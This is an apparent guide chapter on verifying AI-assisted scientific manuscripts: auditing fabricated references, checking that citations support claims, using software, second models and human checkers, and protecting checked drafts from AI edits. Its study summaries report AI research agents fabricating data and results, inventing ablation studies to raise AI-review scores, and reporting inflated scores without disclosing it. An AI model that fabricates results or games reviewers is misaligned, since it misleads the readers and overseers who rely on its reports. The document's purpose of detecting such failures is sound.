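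Some real references never match because they are oddly formatted or no database lists them. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues took that level as the normal error rate and attributed the later excess to language models. For example, if 1.0% of references had failed to match before ChatGPT and 1.4% did afterwards, they would estimate that 0.4% were invented.

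By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central. Among preprints, which authors post before peer review, it was 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 0.39% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science) and 1.91% on SSRN (mostly social science and law). If the trend continued to December, the four collections would contain 146,932 invented references from 2025.

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
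|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million from PubMed Central | 2.5 million from PubMed Central and three preprint servers |
| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | January 2020 to August 2025 |
| References | 97.1 million | 111 million |
| What counts as invented | A title that four databases lack | The rise in unmatched titles since late 2022 |
| Result | 4,046 over the whole period | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 |

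The difference in collections explains only part of the gap. Both studies cover PubMed Central, where Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper. Their rate of 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers is therefore about 1.5 per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues estimate 27 per 10,000 references, about 18 times as many, even though their estimate comes from several months earlier.

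The audit by Topaz and colleagues probably undercounts invented references, mainly because it left out references without PubMed identifiers, a limit that Practical Neurology notes. An invented article has no PubMed ID of its own, so the audit could count an invented reference only if a person or software had attached another article's ID to it. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* suspects that publishers' matching software often does this, and argues that the most blatant fakes are probably among the 23% of references that the audit excluded.

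Topaz and colleagues found that 91% of the flagged references were fabricated, but they did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed. Zhao and colleagues may have overcounted somewhat, because anything besides fabrication that made references harder to match after 2022 would raise their estimate. But they counted only invented titles and accepted loose matches, so they consider their figure a lower bound. The *Lancet* count is better evidence that particular references are fake, while Zhao and colleagues' larger estimate gives a better idea of the scale.

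Neither audit shows how each reference came about. Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts), deliberate misconduct, and changes in which journals PubMed Central includes. In one surgical journal, the same two authors published 11 papers containing a total of 15 fabricated references, a pattern that suggests a paper mill.

Other evidence also suggests that the fake references come from AI assistants. Both audits found the sharpest rise from mid-2024, about when papers written with early assistants would have appeared. On arXiv, Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two fake references, as one would expect if authors accepted an assistant's suggestions without checking them all.

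Newer models seem to invent fewer references. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Губайловский) reports a Stanford study that repeated older tests on 20 models, the latest from late 2026, and found that the newest almost never cite nonexistent works. The audits can't confirm this yet, because their data end by February 2026 and papers take months to appear. Rates also vary by system. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* (Shi) tested six AI systems that write medical manuscripts and found citation hallucination rates from 2.9% to 36.8%.

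### Checking that the work exists

An author can't recognise an invented reference by how it looks. One 2025 paper on a type of bladder surgery had 18 fabricated references out of 30. The fabricated references were all on the paper's narrow topic, with plausible dates and the names of real urologists.

Recognizing an author's name doesn't show that a reference exists, either. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the scholar Sarah Richardson about an invented citation involving her work. The real researchers whom Zhao and colleagues could link to invented references had published, on average, 69% more papers than researchers in comparable real references.

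The check takes four steps:

1. Open the DOI (a permanent code for a publication) or PubMed ID, if the reference has one, and read the title on the page.
2. If there is no identifier, or it leads elsewhere, search for the exact title in quotation marks.
3. Open the work itself on the publisher's site, in an archive or through a library.
4. If it doesn't turn up, look at the journal's contents page for that year and volume, or a library catalogue for a book, and ask whoever added the reference.

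The third step is necessary because search engines now list invented works. Google Scholar creates entries from other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there for works that don't exist. Finding the title in another paper's bibliography doesn't prove that the work exists, because whoever wrote that paper may have copied the reference or used a similar assistant. The author also can't assume that a journal has checked the reference, because 85% of the unmatched references in a sample of bioRxiv preprints were still in the published versions.

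The fourth step keeps real sources from being wrongly flagged. Chris Graf, research integrity director at the publisher Springer Nature, told Retraction Watch (2026) that simple checking tools raise false alarms because authors format references in many ways and often leave out the DOI. Old books and articles in other languages are especially likely to be missing from the usual databases.

A reference whose title resembles that of a real paper also needs care. Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited him, but he didn't recognise the title. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that it resembled a preprint he had posted in 2021. A search that allows small differences might match the reference to that preprint and pass it. But Cabanac's research is about spotting fabricated papers, so someone would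 still have to check why a dental paper was citing it.

### Checking the details

Assistants that search the web find real papers but often get their details wrong. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study in which three models with web search wrote 270 reviews on heart disease. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of the references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% of those from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

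Only 0.6% of the faulty references were entirely made up, fewer than 20 of the 8,050 references. In 77% of the faulty ones, a valid PubMed ID led to a different article. A reader who only tests whether the link works would miss this error, because the link opens a real paper.

Yesil Science describes the problem as real papers "cited for claims they never actually made". Its reported results don't show this, because comparing a reference with PubMed doesn't test whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it. If the title is right and only the ID is wrong, the paper may still support the sentence.

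The author opens the record and compares its title, authors, journal, year, volume, pages and identifier with those in the reference. Importing the record into a reference manager and using it to format the list is safer than having the author or the assistant retype the details. The author should also check which version of a work the reference describes, because a preprint and the published article can have different titles, results and conclusions.

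### Checking that the work supports the sentence

Zhao and colleagues write that citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't contain is more common than citing an invented paper and harder to detect, but they give no rate. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, similarly told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are the "bigger and more important problem".

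Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in assistant-drafted papers in a way that allows a direct comparison with people. The closest figure for AI comes from Singha Roy and colleagues, who found that 27% to 93% of research agents' conclusions were overstated. For people, the closest figure is 25.4% of medical citations, from a 2015 analysis that Fu and Schneider cite.

The agent and human figures measure different things, so they don't show that the best agent does about as well as people and the others do worse. The agents' figures are for whole conclusions, each of which may draw on several documents, while the human figure is for individual citations and includes errors other than overstatement. The 25.4% also shouldn't be compared with the 29% for Claude's references on heart disease, where most of the errors were wrong IDs.

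To check support, the author reads the paper with the citing sentence in view:

1. Write out the claim the reference has to support, with its conditions. If a sentence has three references, decide which part each one is for.
2. Find the passage in the full text that supports the claim, and copy it into the claim ledger with its page number.
3. Apply the test from Rashkin and colleagues: "According to this paper, …"
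4. If the passage cites another work for the point, open that work.
5. Look for anything in the paper that limits the claim, and check the publisher's page for a correction or retraction.

Suppose the mouse draft cites a real paper in which researchers timed rats as they looked for a platform in a tank of water. If the paper only uses latency in its own experiment, it doesn't support the sentence "According to this paper, latency is a standard measure of spatial memory in rodents". It would support a narrower sentence, such as "Researchers have used latency to study spatial memory in rats". To keep the broader one, the author needs a source on how researchers generally measure memory, such as a review of maze tests.

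The fourth step prevents authors from passing on other people's mistakes. Two news reports on the *Lancet* audit contain such mistakes. Retraction Watch gives the number of fabricated references as 4,406 instead of 4,046. CIDRAP reports that 91% of 2,564 affected papers had one or two fabricated references, but there were 2,810 affected papers, and 2,564 is the number that had one or two. An author who cited either report for these figures would be citing a real source, with the correct details, that contains the stated number. The author could find the mistake only by checking the original audit or Columbia's own account of it.

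Reading every source this closely takes time, so the author should begin with the references that matter most to the conclusions. Hosseini distinguishes references that effectively serve as data from less important ones. In the mouse paper, a study the team relied on to choose the drug's dose would come before one on how common memory loss is.

When a reference is invented or doesn't support its sentence, the author should search for evidence on the question itself, for instance "How well does latency measure spatial memory in mice?", and rewrite the sentence to fit the evidence. Topaz told CBS News that false references arise when an author states something as fact and asks AI for a citation. Asking the assistant for a better reference may therefore produce another false one, or a real paper that happens to contain the right words.

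## What software, a second model and the author each catch

Authors can check a draft with rule-based software, with a second language model, or themselves. In the mouse paper, software that runs the GRIM test can reject a mean of 3.42 errors for ten mice. A model that can open latency.R can find that the laboratory used Welch's test. Neither can establish whether the person timing the mice knew which group each mouse was in, because the lab book doesn't record this. The author has to remember or ask.

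| Checker | What it can compare | What it tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with fixed rules | Numbers with one another or with a file, references with a database | A correct value in the wrong sentence, a conclusion that is too broad | Seconds to run, longer to set up |
| A second model | The draft with any text, data and code the author supplies | Whatever the supplied material lacks, and some errors within it | Minutes, plus the time to check its reports |
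| The author | The draft with the files, the lab book and the habits of the field | Additions that sound familiar, and anything there is no time for | Hours or days |

### A model that sees only the paper

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much a model's checking depends on the material it is given. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 machine-learning projects by two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Half the projects in each set had the flaw, which they added by hand where it was too rare. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every project for the flaw twice, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well.

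| Flaw | Paper alone: flawed projects flagged | Paper alone: sound projects flagged | With logs and code: flawed projects flagged | With logs and code: sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable test datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Letting test data into the training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Reporting the more flattering measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the runs that did best on the test data | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
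| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The model flagged sound projects almost as often as flawed ones when given only the paper. Its accuracy was 51%, and chance would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 74% with the logs and code. The log lists every run, including those left out of a paper that reports only the best ones.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in some test data, so a sound method should have scored no more than about 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% and 100% in two of these runs. It had used only part of the data or made up new data, and its papers sometimes didn't mention such changes.

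Even with the logs and code, the model raised many false alarms. If one project in ten had a given flaw, among 100 projects the model would flag about 8 of the 10 flawed ones and 27 of the 90 sound ones. Each prompt described the flaw to look for, so the model might do worse if asked only to check a paper. Newer models may do better, but they can't detect a discarded run from a paper that omits it.

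*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes the same limitation in AI reviewers. The system it presents takes a published paper and its code, searches for an improvement and writes up the result. An AI reviewer sometimes criticized a draft for having too few ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to find out what it contributes. The writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. The reviewer had no result files, so it couldn't detect that the studies didn't exist.

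Prompts that forbade invented results didn't solve the problem. A clear, structured summary of the real results helped more. But when the researchers compared three finished papers with the code and results, at least two still described experiments that nobody had run, in side analyses that readers are less likely to check closely. For one topic, the drafts with the highest review scores contained more invented numbers and claims than the draft the researchers chose.

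Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested papers with no experiments behind them. GPT-5 invented the data and used tricks such as claiming unusually large improvements to make the papers persuasive. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed the text. The researchers used 200 real conference submissions to set two acceptance thresholds. The reviewers' average score passed the stricter threshold for 67% of the papers with exaggerated improvements, and the more lenient one for 82%.

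For 40% of these papers, at least one reviewer raised concerns about integrity, but the concerns often made little difference to the score. Depending on the trick, o3 gave an acceptance-level score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had questioned. Of the few papers o4-mini questioned, it gave at least half such a score.

Jiang and colleagues then asked the three AI reviewers to look for fabrication in 100 papers, half of them real. o3 caught 82% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45% of the real ones, while the other two models caught none. The share of papers accepted under the stricter threshold rose from 28% to 44%. Deliberate deception is harder to catch than an honest author's mistakes, and these models are from 2025, but an author should still ask a checking model for a verdict on each claim, because a paper can get a good overall score despite a serious objection.

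The author should give the checking model the primary material as well as the draft. For the paragraph on latency, that means data/latency.csv, latency.R, the log of the last run and page 41 of the lab book. The author can start a new conversation and ask the model to quote the line that supports each claim or write "no support found". The author then has to look up each quoted line in its source, because Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of 53 unsupported numbers even when it was given the closest entries from the files.

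### When two models agree

A second model's approval would be strong evidence if models made their mistakes independently. Suppose each of two models misses 30% of the false claims in a draft. Then 9% of the false claims will get past both models if their misses are independent, but 30% will if they always miss the same claims.

Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers. Models from the same company also agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points in this comparison and 7 in a larger set of models, so switching to another company's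 model gives limited protection against shared mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another's answers. A grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Similarly, an assistant that tends to describe animal studies as blinded may fail to flag an unsourced "blinded" in another assistant's draft.

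Polling more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote among 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, including most of the questions the vote got wrong.

These were exam questions, so the figures don't show how often two models would miss the same false claim in a manuscript. Schwartz did see three models miss the same terms in his calculation. An author should therefore use disagreement between models to decide where to look first, but shouldn't mark a claim as supported just because the models agree. Pairing a model with a program that follows fixed rules works better than pairing it with another model, because the program is less likely to miss the same errors.

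### How carefully people check

People can notice mistakes that the paper, code and results all share. In one Jr. AI Scientist project, the method had to distinguish images of known categories from images of unknown ones. The test program supplied the images in batches containing only one kind, and the agent's code adjusted each image's result using statistics from its batch. Those statistics contained information about which kind the image was, which inflated the method's scores. Every number in the paper could have matched the result files, but Miyai and colleagues write that an expert would spot the mistake immediately.

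Expertise doesn't guarantee accurate checking, however. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written reports on their own research areas. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the rest, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so even if the specialists misjudged every sound claim, they must also have misjudged about a quarter of the false ones.

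The specialists did better when they had a model's verdict and evidence to examine. Their accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9% after four rounds of choosing between their existing verdict and a model's challenge. They had spent more time with the claims by then, and the models improved from round to round, so the change of task explains only part of the gain. The result still supports having a model find evidence and a person judge it.

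A person also has to act on doubts about a text. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing evidence in more detail would encourage people to do so. Their program splits an assistant's answer into claims and matches them with claims and evidence in the source papers. It marks unsupported claims and lists relevant points the answer left out. The comparison program showed only the source passage behind a sentence, much as commercial assistants do.

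The 26 participants were researchers and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, using PaperTrail for one and the simpler program for the other. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against criticism. They could question an assistant about the papers and had a suggested time of about 20 minutes for each draft.

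| Average result | Simpler program | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the assistant, 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the draft, 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text, 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The drops in trust and ease of use were statistically significant, but the differences in editing and confidence were not. People trusted the assistant less after seeing the evidence laid out, yet they left about as much of its text unchanged.

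More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Answers took around 90 seconds, and one participant found the display cluttered on a small laptop screen. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the new interface took attention away from editing. They also suggest that the interface may have made some people more trusting and others less, or that people left text unchanged because they expected the program to warn them of problems.

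The study can't show whether PaperTrail led to better corrections, because nobody judged the quality of the edits. If a draft gave a planned Mars settlement three villages instead of two, correcting the number would barely affect the similarity score, while a complete rewrite could leave every error in place. With only 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change in editing. The researchers excluded 12 others who finished, some because they rushed and some because delays kept them from engaging with the material.

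The participants were also unpaid and worked on unfamiliar papers they would never have to defend. An author has more at stake and knows the experiment, but may face a deadline too. Showing authors more evidence is therefore unlikely to be enough if they have no time to use it. A ledger partly addresses this by requiring a decision on every claim.

Other recent studies of how authors check references mostly rely on self-reports. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 authors said they copied formatted reference data without checking it. Of 75 who used AI, 13 said they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Among 30 peer reviewers, 77% said they did not check references thoroughly, so authors can't count on peer review to catch errors they miss.

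In the survey *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (2026), researchers reported inspecting AI-written text by hand and comparing it with outside sources. One said they routinely checked that rewritten passages kept their meaning. The survey doesn't measure how many errors these habits catch.

### Whether full checking is worth the time

Checking every claim may take as long as writing the paper without an assistant. Researchers who review evidence from animal experiments report a similar problem in *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026). AI helped them find material faster, but they then spent more effort verifying it, particularly when a summary had no links to the source passages.

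Nobody seems to have timed a full check of an assistant-written manuscript. The following estimate is for a paper of about 6,000 words with 150 claims, and assumes that the files are in order and the author can obtain every reference. The minutes are guesses that authors can replace with their own figures.

| Kind of claim | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 60 | 3 | 3 |
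| Statements about methods | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Claims that rest on a reference | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| Conclusions and interpretations | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Preparing the ledger | – | – | 1 |
| Correcting 15 failed claims | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 150 checked | | 19 |

Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the references. The total falls to about 14 hours if the author has already read the cited papers and needs only five minutes for each claim, and rises to 31 if each claim takes half an hour. The pace suggested to the PaperTrail participants, which many of them found too fast, would allow less than seven hours for 6,000 words.

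The closest timed studies come from systematic reviews, in which researchers copy details from many papers into a table. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* found that a model plus human review took less than 14 minutes per paper, 22 minutes less than a person working alone. In a randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, the task took 27.5 minutes with a model and 34.5 minutes without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Checking an extracted detail against a paper that is open on the screen is easier than checking a claim about an unpublished experiment.

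A fair comparison also has to include the time an author needs to check their own writing, since a third of Gozel's carefully written claims failed. An author who writes with the lab book open already does some of this tracing, so the check should be shorter.

Suppose preparing notes and drafting with an assistant takes 8 hours, and the full check brings the total to 27. An author who would need 40 hours without the assistant, 30 to write the paper and 10 to check it, saves 13 hours. An author who would need only 22 hours, 12 to write and 10 to check, loses 5. The objection is therefore right for some authors and some sections. Anyone who has just gathered every detail for the mouse paper's methods paragraph can probably write it faster than they can check an assistant's version.

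Partial checking saves time but misses some errors. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends checking every reference that a model generates, but only a 25% sample of details that a tool extracts directly from papers. The sample should include each type of item. The course presents this as a rule of thumb and doesn't test it.

A sample is better at revealing a widespread problem than at finding a few errors. If 5 of the 150 claims are wrong, a random sample of 38 will contain one or two of them on average, and has a 23% chance of containing none. If nine are wrong, that chance is still about 7%.

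Checking only a sample of claims is most defensible when many claims have the same origin, such as 60 table cells that one script inserted. The author can check the script and 15 of the cells, then check the rest if any of the 15 is wrong. The author can also reasonably send co-authors a partly checked draft if the ledger shows which claims nobody has checked. Before submission, sampling isn't defensible for AI-generated references, the main results, or statements about what the team did, because a single error there can mislead readers who may have no way to discover it.

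### Dividing the work on one manuscript

The people interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) proposed dividing citation checks between people and AI either by the type of task or by the importance of the citation. Both ideas also work for the rest of a paper. For the mouse manuscript, the division might be:

| Part of the paper | First pass | Final decision |
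|---|---|---|
| Means, percentages and test results | A new script recalculates them, and GRIM and statcheck look for inconsistencies | The author confirms the group and statistic in the file |
| Analysis steps | A second model compares the text with latency.R and the log | The author reads the relevant lines of code |
| Assignment, blinding and exclusions | The author looks in the lab book | The person who ran the experiment confirms the entry or reports the gap |
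| References | Software compares the details with a database, and a model suggests supporting passages | The author reads the passages in the full text |
| Conclusions | A model lists differences from the results in population, cause and certainty | The author chooses the wording, and a co-author compares it with the results |

The software should run first, because its checks take little effort and any corrections will change what the model and the author have to read. The second model then reads one section at a time alongside the primary material. It can fill in the locations and quotations in the ledger, but the author enters the verdicts.

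For the most important numbers, the author should recalculate the value before looking at the model's answer. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues) proposes a similar arrangement for systematic reviews, in which one person and one AI tool extract the data separately and a second person settles the differences. In the paper's test, the two AI tools invented about 4% of the extracted data, which is a good reason to have people both extract the data and settle the differences.

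If only a few hours remain, the author can check claims in the order suggested for the ledger, leave the rest to the software and the second model, and mark those as not checked by a person.

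## Revising without losing the checks, and keeping the record

A verdict in the claim ledger applies only to the wording the author checked. If an assistant later edits the draft, it may rewrite whole passages, and any rewritten sentence may mean something different. The ledger will still list the old claim as supported, so the author needs to identify which sentences changed and check them again.

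### What twenty edits did to documents

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much damage builds up when nobody checks between edits. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers accounting ledgers, recipes, crystallography files and other documents from 52 professional fields.

In the test, a model makes a substantial change to a real document, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, the researchers give it the result and ask it to reverse the change, in this case by merging the files in date order. A model that makes no mistakes recovers the original ledger, so the researchers don't need to write a correct answer for each task. They put 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 edits, per document.

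After each round trip, software scored how much of the original content remained, using separate rules for each kind of document. In a recipe, for example, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting it as 0.2 kg does not.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
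| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 79% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 19% | 15% |

The first three models lost the least, 25% on average, compared with 50% across all 19. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the models preserved it almost perfectly. The models generally did worse with ordinary prose than with code. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

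Scores fell further on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 60% on documents of 10,000. At roughly 8,000 tokens, the length of a 6,000-word paper, it scored 67%. Removing unrelated files from the material raised GPT-5.4's overall score from 72% to 78%. Giving it tools to edit files and run code lowered the score to 68%.

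After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* called the test a stress test with little human checking between steps. It reports a loss of 19% to 34% for strong models, which matches the five best in the paper, and under 1% for Python. It adds that automatic checks and task-specific software can reduce the loss in deployed systems, but gives no figures. The test used only basic tools, so their failure to help is weak evidence about such systems.

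Newer models probably lose less too, since GPT-5.4 came out only 16 months after the version of GPT-4o in the table. Most revisions of a paper are also milder than these edits. Tasks that reorganised a whole document did more damage than local changes, so an author who asks for one clearer paragraph is unlikely to lose a quarter of the manuscript. The risk is greatest when an assistant reorganises a long paper several times and nobody checks it in between.

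### Why a small average loss is misleading

Even a small, steady loss adds up. If every edit preserved 99% of the content, the share left after 20 edits would be

> 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

That is close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's final score, but Laban and colleagues found that a few round trips did a great deal of damage and most did almost none, rather than each edit removing about 1% of the document. They call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure, and such failures caused 81% to 86% of the total loss for the three best models. About 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no critical failure.

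The same average loss can describe very different sets of documents. Suppose each edit has a 5% chance of ruining a fifth of the remaining content and otherwise does no harm. The average loss is still 1% per edit, and the average document still keeps 82% of its content after 20 edits. But 36% of the documents are undamaged, 38% have lost a fifth, and 26% have lost more than a third. An author who checked the first three edits would find no damage 86% of the time, and could wrongly conclude that the assistant was safe to leave unchecked.

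The losses also slowed over time. In a longer test on GPT-5.4, the score was 73% after 20 edits and 59% after 100. If the score had kept falling at the same percentage rate, it would have been 21% after 100 edits.

The damage can be hard to see. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly kept it but introduced errors. One altered year in a reference list is harder to notice than a missing entry.

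### Grammar edits that changed the meaning

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) studied edits closer to the ones authors request. The researchers used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars, written by university students in 2021, before ChatGPT came out. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku and asked for five kinds of revision, including minimal edits and grammar corrections only.

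One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and removed "perhaps". This reversed the comparison, so the reason no longer supported the conclusion.

To measure changes in meaning across all the essays, the researchers converted each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They reduced each list to a point on a flat map and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The students' own revisions produced short arrows in many directions. The models' revisions produced longer arrows that mostly pointed the same way, towards a part of the map where no student's essay had been. Requests to complete or expand an essay moved it furthest, but minimal edits and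 grammar edits also caused clear shifts.

An embedding also responds to vocabulary and tone, so a long arrow doesn't prove that the argument changed. The models' minimal edits raised the number of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, which could account for part of the movement. An embedding may also change very little when "benefits" and "drawbacks" are swapped. The examples show that some conclusions changed, but we can't tell how many from the arrows.

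Some of the expert's comments concerned claims and evidence, so models that had them may have changed the content in response, even when making grammar edits. The comments are unlikely to explain all the changes, though, because the emotional tone of the essays shifted even more when the models worked without the comments.

Student opinion essays are an imperfect stand-in for scientific papers because they contain more personal language and fewer numbers. The three models were also small. But a discussion section has many sentences like the student's, in which the author weighs considerations against each other and hedges the result.

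### The same problem in scientific papers

For *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang (2026) needed to change the presentation of machine-learning papers without changing their claims. In a pilot, a model produced 28 rewrites of whole papers, and none passed the checks. The failures included changes to hedges and to qualifications about what was new, and confusion between what the researchers had achieved and what they intended to do.

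They then told GPT-6 Luna to rewrite one paragraph at a time to make it more convincing to reviewers, while preserving the facts, numbers, sources and strength of each claim. Software checked that numbers, equations, citations and headings were unchanged, and a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, compared the meaning of the two versions. 70.5% of the paragraphs passed these checks.

This doesn't show that a paragraph is safer when a model edits it alone. If each paragraph independently had a 70.5% chance of passing, all the paragraphs in a ten-paragraph text would pass only 3% of the time. Editing paragraphs separately is useful in practice because the author can reject one bad paragraph and keep the rest.

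The checks were not perfect either. One researcher read 20 approved rewrites and found all of them sound, but a sample that small could easily miss a failure rate of several per cent. The researcher also reviewed 30 items that GPT-6.1 Sol had passed and Claude Opus 5.5 had rejected, and judged 13 of them invalid.

Of 20 deletions that had passed both checks, six caused a problem in the remaining text, such as a heading with no text under it or a count of experiments that was now wrong.

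How many claims a model retracts depends heavily on what it is asked to do. Liao and colleagues had models review a paragraph and revise it to answer their own review, three times in a row. In a second series, the models only polished the paragraph each time. The table shows the share of the authors' original claims that the models retracted, by stating that a claim didn't hold, lacked evidence or was true only in a narrower form.

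| Model | Request | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Answer a review | 25.3% | 21.4% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Answer a review | 18.3% | 24.3% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer a review | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Polish | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Polish | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Polish | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Some retractions may be right, but the models were given only the paragraph and couldn't check its claims against the rest of the paper. An author who asks an assistant to answer real reviewers' comments should therefore check every conclusion again. Polishing is much safer, but in another experiment by the same team it still softened 3% to 11% of the claims.

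### A procedure for revising a checked draft

An author can keep most of the earlier checking by limiting what the assistant may change and then confirming that it changed nothing else.

1. **Save the checked draft** under a version number before the assistant sees it.
2. **Lock the numbers.** Replace each one with a name in braces, such as {latency_drug}, and let a script put the values back after the edit.
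3. **Lock the checked sentences.** Leave them out of the text the assistant edits, or use software to confirm that each one comes back word for word. An instruction not to change them isn't enough.
4. **Ask for one small change** to one paragraph, such as "Shorten the second sentence and leave the others as they are".
5. **Compare the two versions** with a program that marks every difference, such as the Compare function in Word or the version-control program Git. In a plain-text file, starting each sentence on a new line makes the changed ones easier to find.
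6. **Recheck every claim the edit touched.** The ledger already has the location and the supporting words, so this is quicker than the first check.
7. **Search the rest of the paper** for text that depends on the change, including the abstract, captions and counts.

Nobody seems to have tested this procedure as a whole. Using small edits and short extracts is consistent with the results from DELEGATE-52, where long documents, unrelated files and large reorganisations all made the damage worse. The last step guards against a failure that *DocOps* (2026) found in agents working on complex documents. Their edits often looked right where they were made, but outdated or misplaced material remained elsewhere in the document.

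The checked discussion of the mouse experiment reads:

> The 10 mice given the drug reached the goal sooner on average than the 12 controls. They may have had better spatial memory, or they may have run faster. We have no record of how we assigned mice to groups, and the person timing the mice knew which had received the drug.

Asked to shorten it, an assistant might return:

> The 10 mice given the drug reached the goal sooner than the 12 controls. This suggests better spatial memory, although faster running may have contributed. We have no record of how we assigned mice to groups, and the timing was not fully blind.

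Every number is still correct. A comparison of the two versions shows four changes that matter:

| Checked wording | New wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "sooner on average" | "sooner" | Readers may think every drug mouse beat every control |
| "may reflect" | "suggests" | The claim about memory is stronger |
| "may simply have run faster" | "may have contributed" | Running speed no longer counts as a full explanation |
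| "knew which mice had received the drug" | "not fully blind" | The text implies that there was some blinding |

The author can keep the shorter first half of the opening sentence and restore the other phrases. If the comparison marks nearly every word as changed, it is easier to treat the paragraph as a new draft and enter its claims in the ledger again.

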